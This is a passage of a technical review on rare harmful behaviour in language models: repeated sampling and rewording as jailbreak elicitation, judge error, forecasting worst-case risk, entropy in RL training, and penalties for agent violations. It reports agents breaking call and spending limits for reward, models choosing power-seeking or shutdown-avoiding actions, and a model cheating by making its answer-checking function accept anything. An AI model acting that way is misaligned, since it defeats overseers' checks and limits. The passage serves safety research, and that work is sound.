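Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they don't report having people check the flagged responses. Their judge is based on the StrongREJECT evaluator. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) compared that evaluator's scores with the median rating of five people, using responses to 60 requests and 17 jailbreak methods. But researchers would need about 30,000 harmless responses without a false alarm to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

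Agreement with another automatic judge would not show that a judge's labels are correct. *TamperBench* (2026) found that a small judge model and the original evaluator gave largely similar results, but the small model had been trained on the original evaluator's scores. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that overall agreement is also a poor guide when harm is rare. If two judges each flag 10 of 10,000 responses and have 5 in common, they agree on 99.9% of all responses but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them flags.

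The results themselves offer some reassurance. If the false-alarm rate were the same for every model and request, it would probably be no higher than about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have flagged more than 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Errors at that rate could explain Olmo's whole result but less than a quarter of the result for Llama-3.1-8B. (The rate may differ between models, since they word their refusals differently.)

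The importance sampling estimates support the same conclusion. Suppose most flagged responses were ordinary refusals that the judge had misread, and that it misreads one refusal in 10,000. Then 1,000 samples from the proposal model would contain such an error for at most about 10% of requests, and the two methods would have disagreed on most requests. They mostly agreed, so the model probably did stop refusing in the flagged responses, though some of them may be too vague or inaccurate to help anyone do harm.

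Other researchers have checked flagged responses by hand. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 responses from Llama 2-7B to each of 50 harmful requests, without jailbreaks and at a temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, which used one response per request, none of three automatic evaluators found any harm. With 100 responses, the share of requests with at least one apparent success depended heavily on the evaluator:

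| Evaluator | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria | 50% |
| Manual check | about 42% |

The phrase search counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the text is incoherent. The manual check was informal and relied on one author's judgement, but it confirmed most of the successes found by the StrongREJECT-style evaluator. By this manual check, repeated sampling produced harmful responses to about 21 of the 50 requests. The sampling software discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so the harmful responses didn't depend on extremely improbable tokens.

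*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a manual review of cases in which the judge had flagged only one of many samples, since these were the most prone to error. Correcting for false alarms lowered the success rates significantly in some settings, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than taking a single greedy response. Most runs contained several harmful responses, so one false alarm rarely changed the outcome.

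*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) was more pessimistic, finding that judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to adversarial prompts, and that false alarms especially inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. It also found that requiring several flagged responses per request makes evaluations more reliable. In the example with one false alarm per 10,000 responses, requiring three flags instead of one would cut the share of wrongly flagged requests from 63% to 8%.

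Given the manual checks, judge error is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The exact percentages are less certain, especially for Olmo-3-7B, where a very small error rate could account for the entire result.

### From refusal training to entropy collapse

These results don't show that entropy collapse preserves harmful responses. Angell and colleagues tested only the finished models and did not compare any model before and after its entropy collapsed. The five models also differ in size, training data and safety training, so we can't attribute the difference between Llama's 74.0% and Olmo's 17.9% to any one part of the training.

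The results show that safety training had not removed these branches, but we can't tell from them whether training penalised a rare harmful response or never sampled it.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the same models with and without a new form of additional safety training, trying up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of each harmful request. With the training, the share of requests for which at least one version drew a harmful response fell from 98% to 14% for Llama2-7B, and from 82% to 12% for Gemma2-2B. Additional training can therefore suppress harmful responses across a wide range of altered prompts, although some remained. This experiment did not isolate the effect of entropy either.

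In all these tests, models wrote a text response to a single message. An agent may need several steps to delete a database. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend importance sampling to conversations with several turns, but they have not tested this.

### Models with the same refusal rate

Before these sampling studies, researchers had already asked whether safety training deletes harmful behaviour or only suppresses it. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces the question through several earlier papers. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that a little further training could weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when users didn't intend it to. Later papers by Jiaming Ji and colleagues and by Yuhan Huang and colleagues examined how the effects of earlier training persist and influence what a model learns next.

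Yang and colleagues tested this directly with Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. They gave one copy of each model safety training. They trained another copy on 1,000 harmful examples first and then gave it the same safety training. Both copies then refused nearly all of 320 harmful test requests. Finally, the researchers trained both copies on the same harmful examples and measured how quickly harmful behaviour returned. The table shows the average share of harmful responses over three runs:

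| Model size | Safety training only: before | Safety training only: after 200 harmful examples | Earlier harmful training: before | Earlier harmful training: after 200 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.2% | 18.5% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 0.2% | 32.9% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 43.3% | 0.0% | 47.3% |

Harmful behaviour returned faster in the copies with earlier harmful training. The difference was clear for the 4-billion-parameter model, where it was 12 percentage points and the runs varied little, but after 800 harmful examples that model's two copies were about equal. For the largest model, the difference was only 4 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 7 to 8 points.

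Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of harmful concepts in the models' internal calculations before the final round of training. On average, they found slightly more in the copies with earlier harmful training. For the largest model, however, those copies had fewer traces in two of eight categories of harm.

Before the final training, Yang and colleagues compared the copies using one response per request at a temperature of zero. A copy that produced a harmful response once in 100 samples and one that did so once in a million could both have produced none in this test, so the copies may already have differed in ways that repeated sampling would have revealed. The experiment also used supervised training and therefore did not test reinforcement learning. It does show that two models with the same refusal rate can need different amounts of further training to become harmful.

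### Volume, temperature and wording

A rare response doesn't need further training to reappear. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Angell and colleagues give the same example and round the result to 1. But 1 is the average number of harmful responses, and 37% of the time there would be none. A billion queries at this rate would produce about 1,000 harmful responses.

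The average rate determines how many harmful responses to expect overall, but a user who keeps retrying one query is affected by the rate for that query. Suppose 100 of the million queries have a rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero. One pass through all the queries still produces one harmful response on average, but a user who repeats one of the risky queries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

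*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that drawing more samples consistently revealed more harm, with diminishing returns beyond a moderate number, and suggests that moderate sampling can find most high-risk behaviour. That may be enough to identify the requests a model handles badly, but it doesn't rule out harm that occurs too rarely for the test to detect.

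Temperature can change the rate itself. For two options at the same position, dividing the logits by the temperature $\tau$ changes their odds to

$$\frac{\pi_\tau(a)}{\pi_\tau(b)} = \left(\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_1(b)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the distribution at temperature 1. Odds of one in a million become one in 10,000 at a temperature of 1.5 and one in 1,000 at a temperature of 2. At 0.5 they fall to one in a trillion.

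The formula can overstate the danger, because a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 meaningless tokens, each with odds of one in a billion relative to the favoured token, a temperature of 1.5 raises their combined odds from one in 10,000 to one in 10. That is a thousandfold increase, compared with a hundredfold increase for the harmful option, so a response that starts harmfully may soon become incoherent. Angell and colleagues didn't measure how temperature affected their rates, though they cite work by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showing that changing the sampling settings alone can elicit harmful responses.

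Angell and colleagues measured how rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful response. They asked another model, Grok-3, to write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around refusals, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for each version. For some versions, the estimate differed from that for the original request by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the wording most likely to produce harm.

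They checked this by drawing 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests, first with the original wording and then with the version that had the highest estimate:

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, original wording | Requests with a harmful response, riskiest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

If the judge wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, only about 1% of requests would be flagged at least once in 100 samples, which is too few to explain these results. The comparison tends to make the rewordings look worse, because it sets the worst of 25 versions against a single original. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some versions more often. Even so, a rate measured with one wording can greatly underestimate the rate for someone who words the same request differently.

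### Forecasting from a smaller test

Since wording matters so much, a developer would like to know how risky the worst of a million future queries will be after testing only a thousand. Jones and colleagues estimate this from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ does. For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large values) predicts that the highest score among $n$ queries grows roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

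$$\psi_{\max}(n) \approx \frac{\ln n - d}{c}$$

Jones and colleagues fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method predicts that it will shrink by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

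To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling or a judge. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

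The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to think a model is safe to release.

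In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues came closer to measuring harmful answers in general. They sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

They also forecast how often different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. The actions included seeking power and avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. An agent that can run commands may also act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

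The main experiments relied on the probability of a specific sentence because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues offer an alternative, which uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest rates of harmful responses among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests would have had rewordings in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

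According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), a related method called SABER can use 100 samples to predict the success rate after 1,000 repeated attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation used, and they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. A forecast based on ordinary agent runs would therefore not cover a deployment where a new permission setting blocks the action the agent usually takes.

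## Does keeping entropy high make training safer?

Training can penalise an unsafe action only if a rollout contains it. A more varied policy samples more unsafe actions, so keeping entropy high could make training safer. But it could also leave those actions more likely in the released model. The outcome depends mostly on whether the reward penalises the unsafe action, ignores it or favours it.

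### The case for

In an earlier example, an agent took its favoured safe action 70% of the time and an unsafe one once in 10,000 runs. Entropy collapse raised the favoured action to 99% and cut the unsafe one to one in 300,000 without any penalty. Suppose now that the grader penalises every violation and that each penalty cuts the unsafe action's probability by a fifth. If its probability is $p$, the next violation takes $1/p$ rollouts on average, and each wait is a quarter longer than the last. Adding up the waits over $N$ rollouts gives

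$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{end}}} \approx \frac{1}{p_{\text{start}}} + \frac{N}{4}$$

With 8.2 million rollouts (1,000 steps at *DAPO*'s batch size), all giving the agent a chance to take the unsafe action, the results are as follows:

| | Entropy stays high | Entropy collapses at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action before penalties | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Number of penalties | 24 | 9 |
| Unsafe action after penalties | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
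| The same, with the favoured action blocked | 1 in 620,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

The two agents would look equally safe in ordinary use. But the agent whose entropy collapsed received fewer penalties, so it is about 26 times as likely to take the unsafe action when something blocks its favoured one. This is the best argument for keeping entropy high, though it assumes a tabular policy in which penalties don't generalise.

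Some indirect evidence suggests that higher entropy leads to more observed violations. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rare solutions to reasoning problems coincide with higher entropy during reinforcement learning. This finding is a correlation and does not concern violations.

Low entropy may also weaken learning in general. Chen and colleagues, who designed the entropy schedules described earlier, cite a proof that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy entropy. This bound applies to the average update, so the update from a single sampled violation can still be large. For rare violations, the main problem with low entropy is therefore that penalties become less frequent, rather than weaker.

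### The case against

If the grader ignores the unsafe action, keeping entropy high loses this advantage. As in the earlier example, the collapse would make the unsafe action thirty times rarer in ordinary use without changing its probability when something blocks the favoured action. Keeping entropy high would then only leave the unsafe action more common in ordinary use.

A permanent entropy bonus can also work against a penalty. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied this in classical reinforcement learning, with simulated control tasks instead of language models. Suppose two actions differ only in that the unsafe one carries a penalty $P$, and the bonus has weight $\alpha$. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the unsafe action are

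$$\frac{\pi(\text{unsafe})}{\pi(\text{safe})} = e^{-P/\alpha}$$

With a penalty of 10, the odds are about one in 22,000 when $\alpha$ is 1 and one in 148 when $\alpha$ is 2. No finite penalty reduces the odds to zero. To keep them constant, the developer has to raise the penalty in proportion to the bonus.

Massiani and colleagues also found a safety benefit. With a large enough penalty for failure, the most likely action is safe in every state from which the agent can still avoid failure. Agents trained with a larger entropy bonus also stayed further from states with few safe options. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, these agents withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions. However, the tests always used the agent's most likely action, whereas developers often sample from language models. The training objective also rewarded future entropy. The bonus commonly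 used for language models acts only on the positions a rollout has reached, so it may not keep an agent away from dangerous situations in the same way.

Another experiment rewarded high or low entropy directly. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and found that refusals had lower entropy than harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.48 and 1.16 nats per token. They then trained models with GRPO on potentially harmful prompts, using only the entropy of each response as the reward. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the models resisted, averaged over 20 attack methods:

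| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Random rewards | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Rewards for high entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| Rewards for low entropy | 99.1% | 98.7% |

Rewarding high entropy made both models less safe and worse at mathematics and programming. But this doesn't show that Clip-Higher or a small entropy bonus would have the same effect when training on another task. Rewarding low entropy worked because refusal was already the confident response to most of these prompts. If an agent's confident response were unsafe, the same training would reinforce it. The low-entropy models also sometimes refused harmless questions late in training.

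A model may also find ways to earn rewards for variety without doing the task better. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes this risk and limits it by capping the diversity reward and reducing its weight during training.

### One unsafe action under three rewards

Clip-Higher lets rare tokens in high-scoring rollouts gain probability faster, including tokens that start an unsafe action. Suppose one token starts the unsafe action and has a probability of one in 100,000. Suppose also that every batch contains it and moves its probability exactly to the clipping limit. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold change takes:

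| Reward for the unsafe action | Plain GRPO (both limits 0.2) | Clip-Higher (upper limit 0.28) | Tighter lower clip (lower limit 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Rises in 38 batches | Rises in 28 batches | Rises in 38 batches |
| Neutral | Tends to drift down | Drifts down less | Drifts down less, or up |
| Negative | Falls in 31 batches | Falls in 31 batches | Falls in 43 batches |

The figures for a negative reward come from $\ln 1000 / (-\ln 0.8) \approx 31$ and $\ln 1000 / (-\ln 0.85) \approx 43$.

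If the reward favours the action, for example because breaking a rule lets the agent finish more work, Clip-Higher brings the action to a probability of 1% ten batches sooner. If the reward penalises the action, Clip-Higher has no direct effect, but a tighter lower clip slows the fall in its probability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a tighter lower clip as a way to stop the policy from abandoning actions prematurely. This helps preserve a promising step in a proof, but it also slows the removal of an action that a developer wants the policy to abandon.

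The reward is neutral if the agent scores equally well with and without the action. Training then pushes the action's probability up and down equally on average, as in the coin-flip experiments by Park and colleagues, and clipping determines how it drifts. The entries for this case are less certain because those experiments measured overall entropy, not the probability of one very rare token.

In practice, most batches would not contain an action this rare. Suppose each batch has 8,192 rollouts, any of which could take the action, and the action's probability changes only after a batch that contains it. A 1,000-fold rise then takes about 101 batches on average in plain GRPO and 76 with Clip-Higher. A 1,000-fold fall takes about 49,000 batches with a lower limit of 0.2 and 75,000 with 0.15, far longer than any of the training runs described so far.

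The difference arises because rewarding an action makes the model sample it more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it, whereas penalising it reduces the chances to penalise it again. Training can therefore make a rare violation common much faster than it can make it negligible. For a violation this rare, whether the reward favours it matters more than which of these clipping limits the developer chooses.

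### Rewarding and penalising real violations

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Xinjie Shen, 2026) clearly shows the effect of the reward. (Shen was not part of the *Safety Instincts* group.) The agent, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on simulated office and software tasks with stated rules that it was able to break. In one task, it completed jobs by computing locally and calling an external service, but it was allowed only a limited number of calls. Calls beyond the limit got more real work done and so earned more reward.

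Shen checked that the agent could complete each task within the rules and that some violation earned more than any compliant strategy. One copy of the agent then trained on the task reward alone, while another trained on the same reward minus one point in any run that broke a rule. In theory, compliance becomes the best strategy if the penalty is larger than the extra reward from the most profitable violation.

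Shen tested both copies and the original model on 24 service-call tasks, with two attempts at each:

| | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule under restricted permission | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed the task safely under restricted permission | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under expanded permission (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The penalty greatly reduced violations. When given expanded permission, the agent made more calls than the restricted limit without breaking the rules in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 68.8% for the base model. But the base model broke a rule in more than a quarter of runs. At that rate, a group of 8 rollouts would contain at least one violation 92% of the time, so the penalty had plenty of violations to act on. The result is weak evidence about whether the penalty would reduce a violation that occurs once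 in 100,000 runs.

Violations also became common on nine tasks where Shen had seen none. The base model broke no rule in 36 attempts at these tasks, but after training on the task reward alone, the agent broke a rule in 32 of 36. Violations may not have been very rare before training, because 36 clean attempts are compatible with an average rate of up to 8%. The rate could have been even higher, because Shen selected these nine tasks from a set of 12 on the basis that the base model had broken no rule on them.

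A rewarded violation can spread even when most training tasks don't reward it. In one run, a quarter of the tasks offered a profitable violation. After 128 updates, the agent committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts at new service-call tasks.

Penalties worked less well once the habit had formed. Shen took an agent already trained on the task reward alone and trained it further with the penalty. It still broke a rule in 34 of 48 service-call attempts, compared with 44 of 48 after further training without it. This supports penalising violations early, but Shen didn't compare different levels of entropy, so we can't tell whether low entropy made the habit harder to remove.

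Shen's experiments also test whether a penalty for one kind of violation reduces another kind that was absent from training, a question that the earlier experiments on DPO and GRPO left open. Agents penalised for exceeding resource limits then attempted tasks that required them to keep test reports and approvals up to date before publishing their work. They completed 89% of attempts safely, compared with 67% for the base model and 53% for agents trained on the task reward alone.

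Generalisation was much weaker in another experiment. Agents trained with penalties on software-repair tasks later broke spending limits in 27 of 48 attempts, compared with 29 for the base model. On a separate set of spending tasks, both broke the limits in 39 of 62 attempts. So penalising one kind of violation can reduce another kind, but not reliably. Violations were common in both experiments, so it is unclear how well penalties generalise to very rare ones.

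### Safety before and after training with verifiable rewards

Most training with verifiable rewards has no explicit safety penalty. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how such training affects harmful responses. It compared six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, with the models they started from. A classifier judged their responses to 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

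The average for reinforcement learning covers six runs with mixed results. If we weight the five collections by size, the share of harmful responses fell by about 9 and 20 percentage points in the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and rose by 1 to 4 points in the other four. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was by far the least safe model at the start, with harmful responses to about 60% of the prompts.

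The models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct allow a closer comparison:

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 44% |

Reinforcement learning reduced safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did here, although the training data also differed. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning maintains safety, but they report a small loss in four of six runs.

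They also prove that, for an idealised optimum with a KL penalty, average safety stays the same if a response's safety is statistically independent of its success at the task. That condition fails for the violations in Shen's tasks that help the agent succeed. Average safety can also stay almost the same while a rare behaviour becomes much more common. If an agent's rate of deleting databases rose from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, its average safety would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Cho and colleagues' test would probably have missed such a change, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the 40 most likely tokens at each position.

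Other comparisons suggest that the result depends on the type of test. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that GRPO increased toxic output less than supervised fine-tuning did, but increased stereotyping the most. The GRPO models also refused some harmless ethics questions and answered questions beyond their knowledge.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to use a search tool mostly still refused harmful requests. But when a small change made them begin with a search, they issued a series of harmful searches, and did so more than the models they were trained from. Under this attack, GRPO reduced safety more than PPO.

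None of these studies compared the same training with and without entropy control, and no published study appears to have measured harmful-output rates that way. The claim that keeping entropy high makes training safer therefore rests on derivations and indirect evidence.

### Sampling more violations without releasing a high-entropy model

Developers can also try to sample unsafe actions in training without making the released model more likely to take them, but each way of doing this creates a mismatch between how the model is trained and how it is used.

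One option is to sample at a higher temperature in training than in use. An action with odds of one in 10,000 at temperature 1 would have odds of about one in 460 at a training temperature of 1.5, and one in 4.6 million at a release temperature of 0.6. Training would penalise the action in many more examples, but those examples would be text that the released model would rarely write. Higher temperatures also produce more nonsensical tokens, so an unsafe action that takes many coherent steps might become rarer.

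*Let it Calm* proposes exploring more at the start of each response than at the end, because early variety is more useful for reasoning. But an unsafe action, such as deleting a database, may come at the end of a long task, when exploration is lowest. Chen and colleagues instead vary entropy over the course of training, raising it in the first half and lowering it in the second. Under that schedule, a violation that first appears late in training would be penalised fewer times while it was still rare.

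Another option is to start episodes in hazardous states. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 runs, an agent reaches a state where it could easily delete a database, and that it deletes the database in 1% of those cases. Starting every episode in that state raises the deletion rate from one in 100,000 to one in 100, so a group of 16 rollouts would include at least one deletion 15% of the time. The search experiment suggests this could be useful, because models that usually refused behaved badly once they had taken a step they would normally avoid.

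But in these episodes, the agent has not made the decisions that led to the hazard, so training would teach it how to respond to the hazard but not how to avoid reaching it. The agent might also respond differently to an artificial history than to one it had produced itself, or become too cautious because hazards were so common in training.

Developers can also write examples of the unsafe action and penalise those. This guarantees that the penalty has examples to act on, but they may not resemble what the agent would do by itself. If they are very unlikely under the policy, penalising them can also cause the squeezing effect described earlier, in which the most likely action gains probability.

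First training the model to produce the examples would reduce the squeezing but could teach the behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could cheat on a number puzzle by changing the files that defined or checked the answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and its cheating rate peaked at about 60%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat only when supervised fine-tuning came first, but its rate then reached about 96%. This model always cheated by making the checking function accept any answer.

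The larger model cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always took the most likely token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at temperature 1. Cheating had become its most likely behaviour, so making the output less random made the model less safe.
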